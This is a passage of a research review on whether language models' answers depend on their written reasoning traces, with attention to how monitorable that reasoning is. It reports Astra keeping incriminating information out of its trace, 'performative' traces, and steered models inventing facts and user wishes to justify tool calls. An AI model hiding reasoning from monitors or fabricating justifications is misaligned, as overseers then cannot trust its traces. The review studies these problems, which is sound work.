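The main public evidence on closed models is a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In early September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra was a *looped transformer*, which runs some of its layers several times before choosing each token. Pachocki replied on X that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Sheffield and colleagues quote this sentence, and the blog post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent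 architecture?* reproduces more of the reply.

The statement gives only a ratio, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth. The ratio is also compatible with a noticeable recent increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that the models just before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. According to the blog post, OpenAI might also have trained the model to use more loops than it currently runs, and could then increase the number later.

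A looped transformer can still write out a reasoning trace. As Sebastian Raschka explains, reusing layers adds computation before the next token, just as ordinary layers do, and doesn't by itself suppress the visible text. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in a *Fortune* article on safety experts' worries about Astra, mistakenly describes the final answer as a looped transformer's only output in natural language. Looping may reduce the number of written steps a model needs, but so may making an ordinary model larger.

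### Designs that carry results forward in activations

Looping lengthens the chain of computation between two tokens by a limited factor. Other designs let the chain continue from one token to the next without passing through text.

In *continuous latent reasoning*, the model feeds its top-layer activations straight back into the bottom layer instead of producing a token. Hao and colleagues at Meta proposed one such method, COCONUT, in 2024. After 1,000 such steps, the opaque depth is 1,000 times that of a single pass.

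A full-bandwidth transformer still chooses a token at every step, but it also passes on the activations that produced it. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) gives the rule as:

$$h_t = f_\theta(e_t \otimes h_{t-1};\, C)$$

Here $e_t$ is the row of numbers that represents the latest token, $h_{t-1}$ is the top layer's output from the previous step, and $C$ is the stored activations from earlier positions. An ordinary transformer would start from $e_t$ alone. In the combination ⊗, the activations supply the content and the token only scales it up or down. The paper presents lifting the depth limit as the design's main benefit. It also describes the activations as a scratchpad that relieves "the pressure to verbalize intermediate state".

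Researchers are developing this idea quickly. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) also passes on the top-layer result, and adds "latent thought tokens", which give the network extra passes beyond those for ordinary tokens. In *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), each part of the network can read the previous position's results from its own level and every level above it, which provides the downward path that an ordinary transformer lacks.

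Text diffusion models instead produce a whole passage at once and revise all of it over several rounds. If only the draft passes from one round to the next, every draft counts as readable under both definitions, so the opaque depth is that of one round. Google's DiffusionGemma also passes activations between rounds, so its opaque depth is much greater. Even when only the draft is passed on, Sheffield and colleagues suspect that the intermediate drafts would be harder to follow than an ordinary trace, because the model can change thousands of words at a time.

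The table compares the designs, assuming that one run through the network has a depth of 5,000.

| Design | What one step passes to the next | Longest chain without readable text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | a token | 5,000 |
| Looped transformer, four full runs per token | a token | 20,000 |
| Continuous latent reasoning, 1,000 steps | activations | 5 million |
| Full-bandwidth transformer, 1,000 tokens | a token and activations | 5 million |
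| Text diffusion, drafts only | a draft | 5,000 |
| Text diffusion with activations, 50 rounds | a draft and activations | 250,000 |

The figure for looped transformers assumes that each layer reads stored activations only from its own stage of the loop. Sheffield and colleagues warn that the chain can grow with every token if different stages share stored activations.

Whether a model has to do long serial work through tokens therefore depends on its architecture. The theorems support premise 1 for ordinary transformers and, to a limited extent, for looped ones, but not for full-bandwidth transformers. A full-bandwidth transformer could print the same six lines about the cups while its activations carried the order forward, so deleting a line might make no difference. The model might still be thinking, but it wouldn't need the trace to do so.

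### Needing written steps and using them

Even for ordinary transformers, a proof that some problems require written steps doesn't establish that a given trace performs the required computation. The theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their results don't directly imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. Li and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence that they can, but the researchers trained small networks on correct steps they had written, whereas outcome reward provides no such steps.

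The theorems also don't establish how long a problem has to be before a particular model needs to write anything. The pairing method suggests that a deep network could, in principle, handle a great many swaps in one pass. Finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 takes only three divisions, and a large model may well manage that without a trace. If it writes one anyway, the theory doesn't settle whether the trace contributes anything. The number of tokens alone isn't enough either, since a row of dots carries no partial result from one pass to the next. The steps also have to build on each other in a single chain, which for some problems provably beats any reasonable number of shorter parallel chains.

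The proofs also don't require the tokens to be readable. A model could number the 120 orders of the cups arbitrarily and write "87" instead of "B C A E D", and every theorem would still hold. The theory supports the causal claim but not the content claim in its ordinary sense. Models first learn what words mean by predicting human text, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer as a separate reason to expect readable traces. They add that training for correct answers creates a different incentive, and that enough of it could make traces harder to interpret. Traces can also become less informative while remaining in plain language. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controls its own trace better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

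## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

Complexity theory gives a reason to expect that some answers depend on written steps. To test whether trained models' answers do, researchers change a step and see what happens to the answer, force the model to answer early, or try to predict the answer from the model's activations.

### What the three methods can show

In the trace that finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 by writing the remainders 147 and 21, a researcher can change 147 to 150 and ask the model for its answer. If the model answers 6, which follows from the false remainder, it used the step. If it still answers 21, it may have ignored the step, corrected the mistake, or found the right number elsewhere in the trace. Edited text can also confuse a model because the model would never have written it. *Resampling* avoids this problem. The researcher cuts the trace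 just before a step, has the model generate its own continuation many times, and compares the answers with those from runs that keep the step.

Researchers can force an early answer by cutting the trace at some point and adding words such as "the final answer is". A model that answers 21 before writing any remainders didn't need the rest of the trace to reach that answer. A wrong early answer is harder to interpret, because the interruption itself may have caused the error. The method also misses steps that help only later, such as a decision to try a different approach.

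A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations, in this case the answer the model will eventually give. Probes can detect an answer before the model writes it, without interrupting the model. But a successful probe shows only that the activations contain information about the answer. The model might not use that information, and might not have settled on the answer.

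In 2023, before companies trained reasoning models with outcome rewards, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' answers depended on their written steps. They made models answer before finishing their reasoning, and in other tests they altered the steps. They found that the answers' dependence on the steps varied between tasks and tended to be weaker in larger models.

### Easy and hard questions in Reasoning Theater

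*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, using two multiple-choice tests with four options per question. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mainly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

At each point in a trace, they compared three predictions of the model's final choice: one from a probe, one from forcing the model to answer, and one from a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw the question and the trace so far. The monitor had to judge which option the model was leaning toward without solving the question itself, and could reply that it was too early to tell.

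The best probe for R1 on MMLU was right 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. An identical probe trained on random labels was right 28% of the time, about the same as guessing, so the real probe wasn't just solving the questions itself. A simpler probe that used the activations at one token at a time reached 32%, which suggests that the model's answer isn't in a readable form at every token.

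On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the monitor's accuracy rose along the trace and how fast the other two did:

| Model and test | Probe vs. monitor | Forced answer vs. monitor |
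|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A value of zero would mean that extra text improved both predictions at the same rate. R1 comes close to that on the hard questions, but gpt-oss's difference falls by only about half. The figures also depend partly on how explicitly a model writes about its leanings. The more important result for premise 1 is that forced answers on MMLU were already good at the start, so the text that followed added little.

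Boppana and colleagues call a trace *performative* if the model keeps writing as though it were undecided when it is already confident. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Throughout, the probe gave the same option a probability above 90%. On a question about Python 3, by contrast, R1 first favored the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 it wrote about how the versions differ, and both the text and the probe switched to the right answer.

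Whether a question is easy depends on the model. For R1's smallest distilled version (a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs), the probe's accuracy started near chance on MMLU and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace.

Backtracking and sudden realizations were less common when the model was confident. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from R1, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Those traces contained 2.0 such moments per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. For gpt-oss, the rates were 5.3 and 9.6. According to the paper's abstract, these moments occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe, but that is too strong for a difference of about two to one.

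The timing within a trace was even less clear. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a large shift in the probe's output as at other times. This didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, the results for gpt-oss were mixed, and changing the length of the ten-step window changed the pattern. So backtracking is a sign that a question is unsettled for the model, but not a reliable sign that the model is changing its mind at that moment.

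If a model has its answer early, software can save tokens by stopping it there. For R1 on MMLU, stopping once the probe was 95% confident and using the probe's choice as the answer kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved 50% of the tokens. The abstract reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy, presumably at other thresholds.

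However, a probe can pick up the next word a model will write rather than a decision about the answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, had Qwen3.5-4B write out its reasoning on puzzles with several candidate answers, and examined its activations just before it first named a wrong candidate. One probe predicted which candidate the model was about to name, and was right 97% of the time. Another probe of the same kind predicted the final answer, and was right 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing.

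That doesn't seem to explain the MMLU results. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with thinking on, the final answer was much easier to predict than the next option the model would mention. They could predict the final answer well above the baseline even before the model had mentioned any option. They caution that this doesn't show when the model commits to its answer.

### Steps that seem to make no difference

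Early stopping assumes that the useful part of a trace comes first. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* tests this by forcing an answer after every sentence in traces from three open-weight models. The researchers dropped problems that a model could solve without a trace, so the results don't show how often a trace is needed. In the remaining traces, confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. On average, the jump came around the middle of the trace. It often came after only 13–23% of the tokens in Gemma 4, but after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b.

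They then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME problems, each by up to five. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers up to the jump, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed half the numbers, these figures fell to 27% and 72%.

This is strong evidence that the answers depended on the earlier text. The evidence that the later text did not affect them is weaker, because corrupting the later steps left the earlier ones intact, while corrupting the earlier steps also removed the later ones. Corrupting half the later numbers still changed 28% of the answers, so the model was clearly using those numbers, although some of them may only have restated the answer.

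Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, found that useful and useless steps are mixed together throughout a trace. They scored each step by altering its numbers by up to three, or deleting the step if it had no numbers, and forcing an answer straight afterwards. They did this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. If $s$ is the step, $s'$ its altered version, $C$ the earlier steps and $y^*$ the model's original answer, the effect of the step is:

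$$\Delta_C(s) = P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')$$

The *True-Thinking Score* is the average size of the two effects:

$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}(s)| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}(s)|\right)$$

The second test matters because a step can repeat information the model already has. Suppose a model has found the right answer and then checks it by another method. In the first test, with the earlier steps intact, altering the check might lower the model's confidence only from 98% to 96%. In the second, with the earlier steps altered, its confidence might be 70% with the correct check and 10% with the altered one. The score would be the average of the two drops, (0.02 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.31, almost all of it from the second test.

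Zhao and colleagues call steps that influence the answer *true thinking* and those with almost no effect *decorative*. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less for influence on the answer, compared with about 35% from Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. On AIME problems, steps from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 averaged about 0.03, with 6.4% scoring above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7.

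Many calculations and some checks scored low. In an earlier summary of the study by Zhao and colleagues, 12% of the distilled Qwen model's self-checking steps and 21% of a small Nemotron model's scored below 0.005. Even after a correct check, the model sometimes followed the earlier altered steps to a wrong answer.

The scores predict which steps a model can do without. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from its traces, but it lost accuracy quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring ones. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on its own shortened traces. Its average trace on MATH fell by a third, from 732 tokens to 488 (the paper describes this as a 66% cut), while its accuracy stayed at 88%.

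Whether a model uses a step also depends on the model's activations, even when the words stay the same. The researchers took the average difference in activations between high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to the model's activations while it processed an altered step that it had been ignoring. On one set of competition problems, this made the distilled Qwen model change its correct answer to a wrong one in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random change of the same size.

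A low score doesn't always mean a step is useless, though. The test makes the model answer right after the step, so it can miss a step that matters only by affecting what the model writes next.

### Sentences that change the course of a trace

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used resampling to find such steps. They took ten difficult math problems that a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 solved 25–75% of the time, and chose one correct and one incorrect trace for each. At every sentence, they let the model finish the problem 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times without it. They then kept only the runs in which the model had replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning. The sentence's importance is the difference between the two sets of answers:

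$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A \mid S)\,\right]$$

Here $S$ is the original sentence, $T$ is its replacement, and $A$ and $A'$ are the final answers with and without $S$. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero if they are identical.

Plans and expressions of doubt, including backtracking, mattered most. Calculations mattered less, because the model tended to do the same calculation anyway once it had chosen a plan. With forced answers, calculations had the largest effect instead.

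In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which takes only three bits, so the right answer is 19. In sentence 13 the model began converting the number to decimal instead, and its chance of reaching the right answer rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

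Later steps also depended on earlier ones. Bogdan and colleagues blocked the network's access to one sentence at a time and measured how this changed its predictions for each later sentence. In the binary problem, this linked the model's decision to recheck its first answer to the point, some 30 sentences later, where it found that 20 and 19 disagreed. The links broadly matched those from resampling in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was weak, at 0.20. The study also used problems where the model's success was uncertain, and a single sentence is most likely to matter on such problems.

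*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to 180 problems and small Qwen3 models, mostly with thinking off. It found that readers can't easily tell which sentences matter. In one trace, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup. That sentence had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from 52% to 94%.

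### The view that the reasoning is in the activations

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should by default look for reasoning in the model's changing activations and treat the text as only a partial view of it. Wang compares this view with two rivals. One holds that reasoning happens mainly through the visible text, and the other that it depends on the amount of computation, whatever form that takes.

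Wang gives three arguments that reasoning happens in the activations. Traces often leave out what influenced the answer, probes can detect answers before the model writes them, and changing the activations directly can improve reasoning without a written trace. Wang gives the most weight to this last kind of evidence and treats evidence from probes alone as only suggestive.

In Wang's own experiments, the best approach depended on the task. With equal compute, methods that changed the activations did best on grade-school math, and methods that changed the text did best on questions where the model had to follow an explicit plan for retrieving information. Extra computation did best on harder math where searching helps, and no approach clearly led on coding. The leads were small, between 1.9 and 3.4 percentage points.

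One test compared the text and the activations directly. On grade-school math, the model scored 4.9 points higher when Wang kept the relevant activations and corrupted the text than when Wang kept the text and removed those activations. On the retrieval questions, keeping the text was better by 1.9 points. Wang therefore presents the view as a default that further experiments could overturn, and accepts that text can matter more in some tasks.

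In an ordinary transformer, however, the activations at each token depend on the tokens before it, so preserving activations computed from a written step may also preserve that step's effect. The reasoning could therefore be in the activations even if the model needs to write the steps. The argument that generating a trace is thinking already includes the forward passes, so Wang's view undermines it only if the activations determine the answer without depending on the text.

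Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for decisions that models make before they write any text. They studied whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an outside tool, such as a weather service. Before the model had written anything, a simple probe could predict the decision with a score above 0.90 for both models on each of two sets of requests, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe's accuracy dipped early in the trace and was almost perfect by the end. Its first prediction agreed with its last more than 80% of the time.

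Early prediction may be possible partly because some of these decisions are easy. For example, some requests came with no tools. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a model that could act or abstain. Three-quarters of the way through the trace, a probe scored 0.64–0.68, about the same as the 0.63 scored by a classifier that used only text. The probe reached 0.98 only at the end of the trace.

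To test whether the early signal affects the decision, Esakkiraja and colleagues took the average difference in activations between cases with and without a tool call, then added it to the model's activations or subtracted it from them. At the strongest setting, this reversed 11–79% of decisions, depending on the model, the requests and the direction of the change. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play the song. With the altered activations, it reasoned in favor of setting the volume to 100, then did so.

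Such invented justifications were common. Two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which the researchers had pushed Qwen3-4B into a tool call on the first set of requests. In 53 of them, the model had made up facts, values or user wishes to support the call.

This shows that a trace can contain reasons for a choice that something else caused. It doesn't show that the choice was fixed before the text began, because the researchers kept altering the activations while the model wrote. Qwen3-4B was also easier to push into a tool call with thinking on (62%) than with thinking off (29%) on the same set of requests. If the trace were only an explanation after the fact, it's not obvious why turning thinking on would more than double the effect. The bad reasons in the trace may have helped cause the tool call.

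### Difficulty and redundancy

One reply to the evidence of idle text is that a model depends on its trace when a problem is hard for it. Premise 1 is only about some problems, so R1's needless deliberation over a recall question doesn't refute it. The GPQA-Diamond results support this reply. So do those of Du and colleagues, who found that traces on AIME problems almost always contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer, and that such traces were less common on easier tests. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), nearly all the models also became more likely to give their final answer as they received more of their own trace.

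Zhao and colleagues object that models write many decorative steps even on AIME problems, and *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* finds that the amount of idle text after the jump depends more on the model than on the problem's difficulty. Both findings are compatible with the reply, because a hard problem can make a few steps essential without making the rest useful. Difficulty is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a model needs to write any steps, but a poor guide to how many of the steps it writes are needed.

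Redundancy makes it easy to underestimate that amount. If a trace contains the remainder 147 twice, deleting either copy may leave the answer unchanged, even if the model used both and would fail if both were deleted. Testing steps one at a time can therefore make each look unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues' second test helps with this, as does deleting many steps at once. The importance of checks is also easy to underestimate, because a check that finds no mistake doesn't change the answer, though the same check might have corrected it in a run where the model had made a mistake.

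The same mistake is possible with a whole trace. Du and colleagues found that turning thinking on in the smallest Qwen3 model raised the share of traces that were already likely to end correctly at the first step from 24% to 61%. They conclude that such problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But they estimated that likelihood by letting the model write the rest of the trace, so the model may still have needed those steps, just as someone who is good at long division will probably get the right answer but still has to do the division.

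## Whether the meaning of the steps matters

An answer can depend on a trace without depending on what the trace means. Premise 2 is that the tokens affect the answer through their content, so that later forward passes use "147" as the number 147. The best-known evidence against this premise comes from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which trained small models to write traces unrelated to the problem. The models often solved the problem anyway.

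### Mazes with a search log

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, chose a task in which a program can check every line of a trace. The model has to find a path from a start cell to a goal cell in a grid of 30 × 30 cells, some of which are walls. A standard algorithm called A* solves such mazes. It keeps an open list of cells it has discovered and a closed list of cells it has finished with. For each cell $n$ it calculates

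$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of moves from the start and $h(n)$ is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. A* repeatedly closes the open cell with the lowest $f$ and adds that cell's free neighbors to the open list, until it closes the goal.

Each operation becomes one line of the trace. Suppose the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5). A* first writes "close 1 3 c0 c3", where c0 means it has made no moves and c3 means the goal is three moves away. If the cell above is free, A* also writes "create 1 4 c1 c2". The checker replays these lines and rejects the trace if, for example, a line enters a wall or closes a cell that isn't on the open list, or if the trace leads to a different path from the one the model gives as its answer.

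The models had about 380 million parameters and started from random values. Each model learned from 500,000 mazes, along with the A* log and shortest path for every maze. The researchers made one set of mazes with Wilson's algorithm, which produces no loops, and the other by scattering walls at random, which allows loops.

The model trained on mazes without loops found a correct path in 79.9% of new mazes of that kind, and 97.7% of those paths came with a valid trace. With scattered walls, the figures were 56.2% and 81.1%, so almost a fifth of the correct paths followed an invalid search. Correct paths were also less likely to have valid traces on harder mazes. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 training mazes, 87.9% of correct paths had valid traces when the search was as long as in training, but only 51.8% did for the longest searches.

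The test is strict, though, because a single error invalidates a trace of several thousand tokens, even if the rest describes the maze correctly. These results show that a model can reach the right path after writing a flawed trace, but not that it ignored the trace.

### Logs from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained new models on shuffled logs, so that each maze kept its own correct path but came with the log of a search through a different maze. The table shows the share of correct paths. The caves in the last column are open, looping spaces that were not in either kind of model's training data.

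| Training mazes | Logs in training | Same kind of maze | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | none | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| No loops | correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| No loops | swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Scattered walls | correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Scattered walls | swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid trace but did as well as the others or much better. For scattered walls, the model trained on swapped logs stayed ahead when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting values and when they shuffled the logs differently.

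Further training with outcome reward raised accuracy without making the traces more valid. The model trained on correct logs from scattered-wall mazes went from 56.2% to 89.1% accuracy, while the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The model trained on swapped logs from mazes without loops went from 83.3% to 99.5% accuracy and still produced no valid traces.

A swapped log contains no information about the maze the model is solving, so the model must compute the path in its activations, either while it writes the log or while it writes the path. This refutes the view that written steps help *only* through their meaning.

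It is much weaker evidence about how a model trained on correct logs uses them. Someone can learn to add up a bill while reciting a poem, but that doesn't show that a person who writes down subtotals ignores them. To test whether a model trained on correct logs uses its log, researchers would have to replace the log with one from another maze and see whether the path changes. The experiments in *Beyond Semantics* compare models with different training instead.

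One of those experiments suggests that models use the logs when they can rely on them. With 50,000 training mazes, accuracy dropped when the researchers swapped some of the logs and recovered when they swapped all of them. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that a trace helps because it is consistent rather than correct. But a mixture should not have lowered the accuracy of a model that ignored the logs. A model that used them would do badly if a quarter or half were about the wrong maze, and would learn to ignore them once they all were.

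The advantage of swapped logs also disappeared in a larger model that had already learned from ordinary text. Valmeekam and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B further training on 50,000 mazes without loops, with the search log in plain English. They then tested it on five kinds of maze:

| Logs in training | Same kind | Short dead ends | Long corridors | Caves | Scattered walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
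| Correct | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, because the model trained on swapped logs did far better than Qwen3-8B did before the extra training, when it solved 1.3% of the first kind of maze. The fairer comparison is with the model trained on paths alone. The model trained on swapped logs showed no real gain over that one on any kind of maze, and it did much worse on the caves. Correct logs helped considerably on mazes with long corridors but did some harm on the caves. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-8B may already have been trained on mazes, which would explain why it hardly needed a log.

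### Word problems with checkable steps

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, a later study that Kambhampati co-wrote, reports different results. It uses iGSM, a collection of artificial school math problems. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of organs of each type in a manatee, and the model has to calculate the number of organs per marsh. Each sentence of the trace calculates one quantity. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so 21 + 18 is 16.

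The researchers trained 124-million-parameter models on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on longer ones. They trained some models on correct traces, some on swapped traces, some without traces, and some on *scrambled* traces, in which the tokens of the opening sentences were in random order and the remaining sentences were intact.

| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
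|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |

The swapped model scored 81.7%, less than the model that wrote no trace at all, though a program that always answered zero would score only about 15%. The swapped model solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, then got steadily worse as the number of operations grew. On problems with 15 operations, the model with correct traces scored almost 80 percentage points higher than the swapped model. The study concludes that "trace semantics matter for generalization", although the group behind it is known for emphasizing the opposite.

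Scrambling the first 10% of sentences did not lower accuracy, although no trace with a scrambled opening can pass the checker. This is weaker evidence that the steps' meaning doesn't matter than it may seem, because about four-fifths of the tokens were still in their proper order and the scrambled part still contained the right names and values. Accuracy fell as more of the sentences were scrambled.

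Even the model trained on correct traces often wrote invalid ones on hard problems. With 23 operations, 31.6% of its correct answers followed an invalid trace. About half of those traces had no visible fault in form or arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantity or one that wasn't in the problem. But the checker rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even when it equals the right one. If a marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands, a model that adds the wrong 21 still passes the right total to the next step. Premise 2 requires only that later steps use the total, not that the derivation is valid.

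One possible reason that swapped traces help so much with mazes and not with word problems is the form of the answer. A path through a maze is a long series of written moves, and the model can work out each move from the ones before. The answer to an iGSM problem is a single number below 23, so any intermediate result that the model needs to write down has to go in the trace.

### Wrong traces in question answering

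In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested pretrained Llama and Qwen models on question answering. They broke each question into smaller problems that a program could check, and used these to build traces. One training set paired correct traces with correct answers, and another paired incorrect traces with the same answers. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, the models trained on incorrect traces did better.

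Correct traces didn't guarantee correct answers either. After training on correct traces, Llama-3.2-1B wrote a correct trace followed by a wrong answer in up to 52% of cases on CoTemp, which has questions about time, and in 95% on MARCO, which is based on web searches. On bAbI, which uses very simple stories, it did so in only 5.5%. A small Qwen model had similar figures. Because the range is so wide, the result probably depends on how much of the answer the trace determines. In a simple story, the last step may practically be the answer, but a search question can leave a lot to do after the model has identified the right kind of question or document.

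The researchers also trained models on traces from DeepSeek-R1. These gave the highest accuracy for every model except Qwen3-8B, and the tidy, checkable traces gave the lowest. People who read both kinds found R1's long, meandering traces the hardest to understand. A trace that is easy for people to follow therefore isn't necessarily the most useful one for a model, which is a good reason not to judge traces by their readability. Unlike the swapped logs, though, this comparison doesn't test whether meaning matters, because R1's traces are not meaningless.

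### Rows of dots

Dots are a simpler test than swapped logs because they have no content. In 2023, neither Claude 2 nor GPT-3.5 did better on ordinary questions when a row of dots replaced the written reasoning. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a transformer can still learn to use such *filler tokens*.

Their main task, 3SUM, asks whether any three items in a list add up to zero, adding each digit position separately and keeping only the last digit of each sum. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three items work, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10, which leaves 00. A model can solve this by adding every pair and checking whether a third item brings the total to zero. For example, 75 and 22 give 97, and adding 13 gives 00.

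They trained a model with four layers and 34 million parameters on 10 million examples. For lists of 12 items, each with three digits, it scored 66%, close to guessing, when it had to answer at once. With filler dots before the answer, it scored 100%. In a second task, the model had to count pairs that added up to zero, but was told only at the end of the list how the digits had been disguised. It scored 78.7% without intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler, and 95.1% with written steps.

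Dots help because each one gives the network another position at which to calculate something. The network can add the first and second items at one dot, the first and third at another, and so on. Higher layers can then check for a third item that completes each pair. None of these sums depends on another, so the network can do them all in parallel.

Dots can't carry a result back to the bottom of the network. When a model writes "147", its next pass can start from that number, but after a dot the next pass starts from a dot, whatever the network has just calculated. Stored activations don't lift the limit on depth. Dots therefore make the computation wider but not deeper, and a transformer with any polynomial number of them remains within TC⁰. They might help a model check many pairs of cups at once, but they wouldn't let it follow an arbitrarily long series of swaps.

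The model also needed special training. In the training that worked, half of the examples contained written sums that the model could do in parallel, and the other half had dots in place of the sums. When all the examples had dots, accuracy stayed at about 71%. When the written examples used a more human method, in which each step depended on the results of earlier steps, eight of nine models failed to use the dots. Pfau and colleagues therefore thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from dots.

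### Filler in current models

Larger models have since learned to use filler without any such training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) made Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition problems immediately. The model got 45% right, and 51% when a row of numbers followed the problem.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found the same in models with open weights. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's score from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, and from 54% to 72% on questions such as "What is Mozart's age at death plus 93?" It raised the score by only three points on a task that required adding two recalled numbers. Dots, ordered numbers and ordered letters worked about equally well, but jumbled numbers or letters worked less well. Filler also helped Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, when its reasoning trace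 was suppressed, even when it generated the dots itself. A large Qwen model barely benefited.

The activations at the dots' positions contained information about the problem, even though the dots themselves had no meaning. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two numerical facts, Brauer and colleagues could detect the first fact at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. They also copied the stored activations at 100 dots from one question to another that used a different fact. In 13% of cases, the model then gave the answer to the question the activations came from, although the visible text was the same.

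A current model can reason without readable steps, at least on tasks that take only a few. Brauer and colleagues compared reasoning over dots with ordinary written reasoning on systems of equations. With dots, the intermediate results appeared in the same order of layers as when the model answered at once, but spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each result appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if the model were working out the steps it writes, rather than using the words only as extra positions for hidden computation, as it uses the dots.

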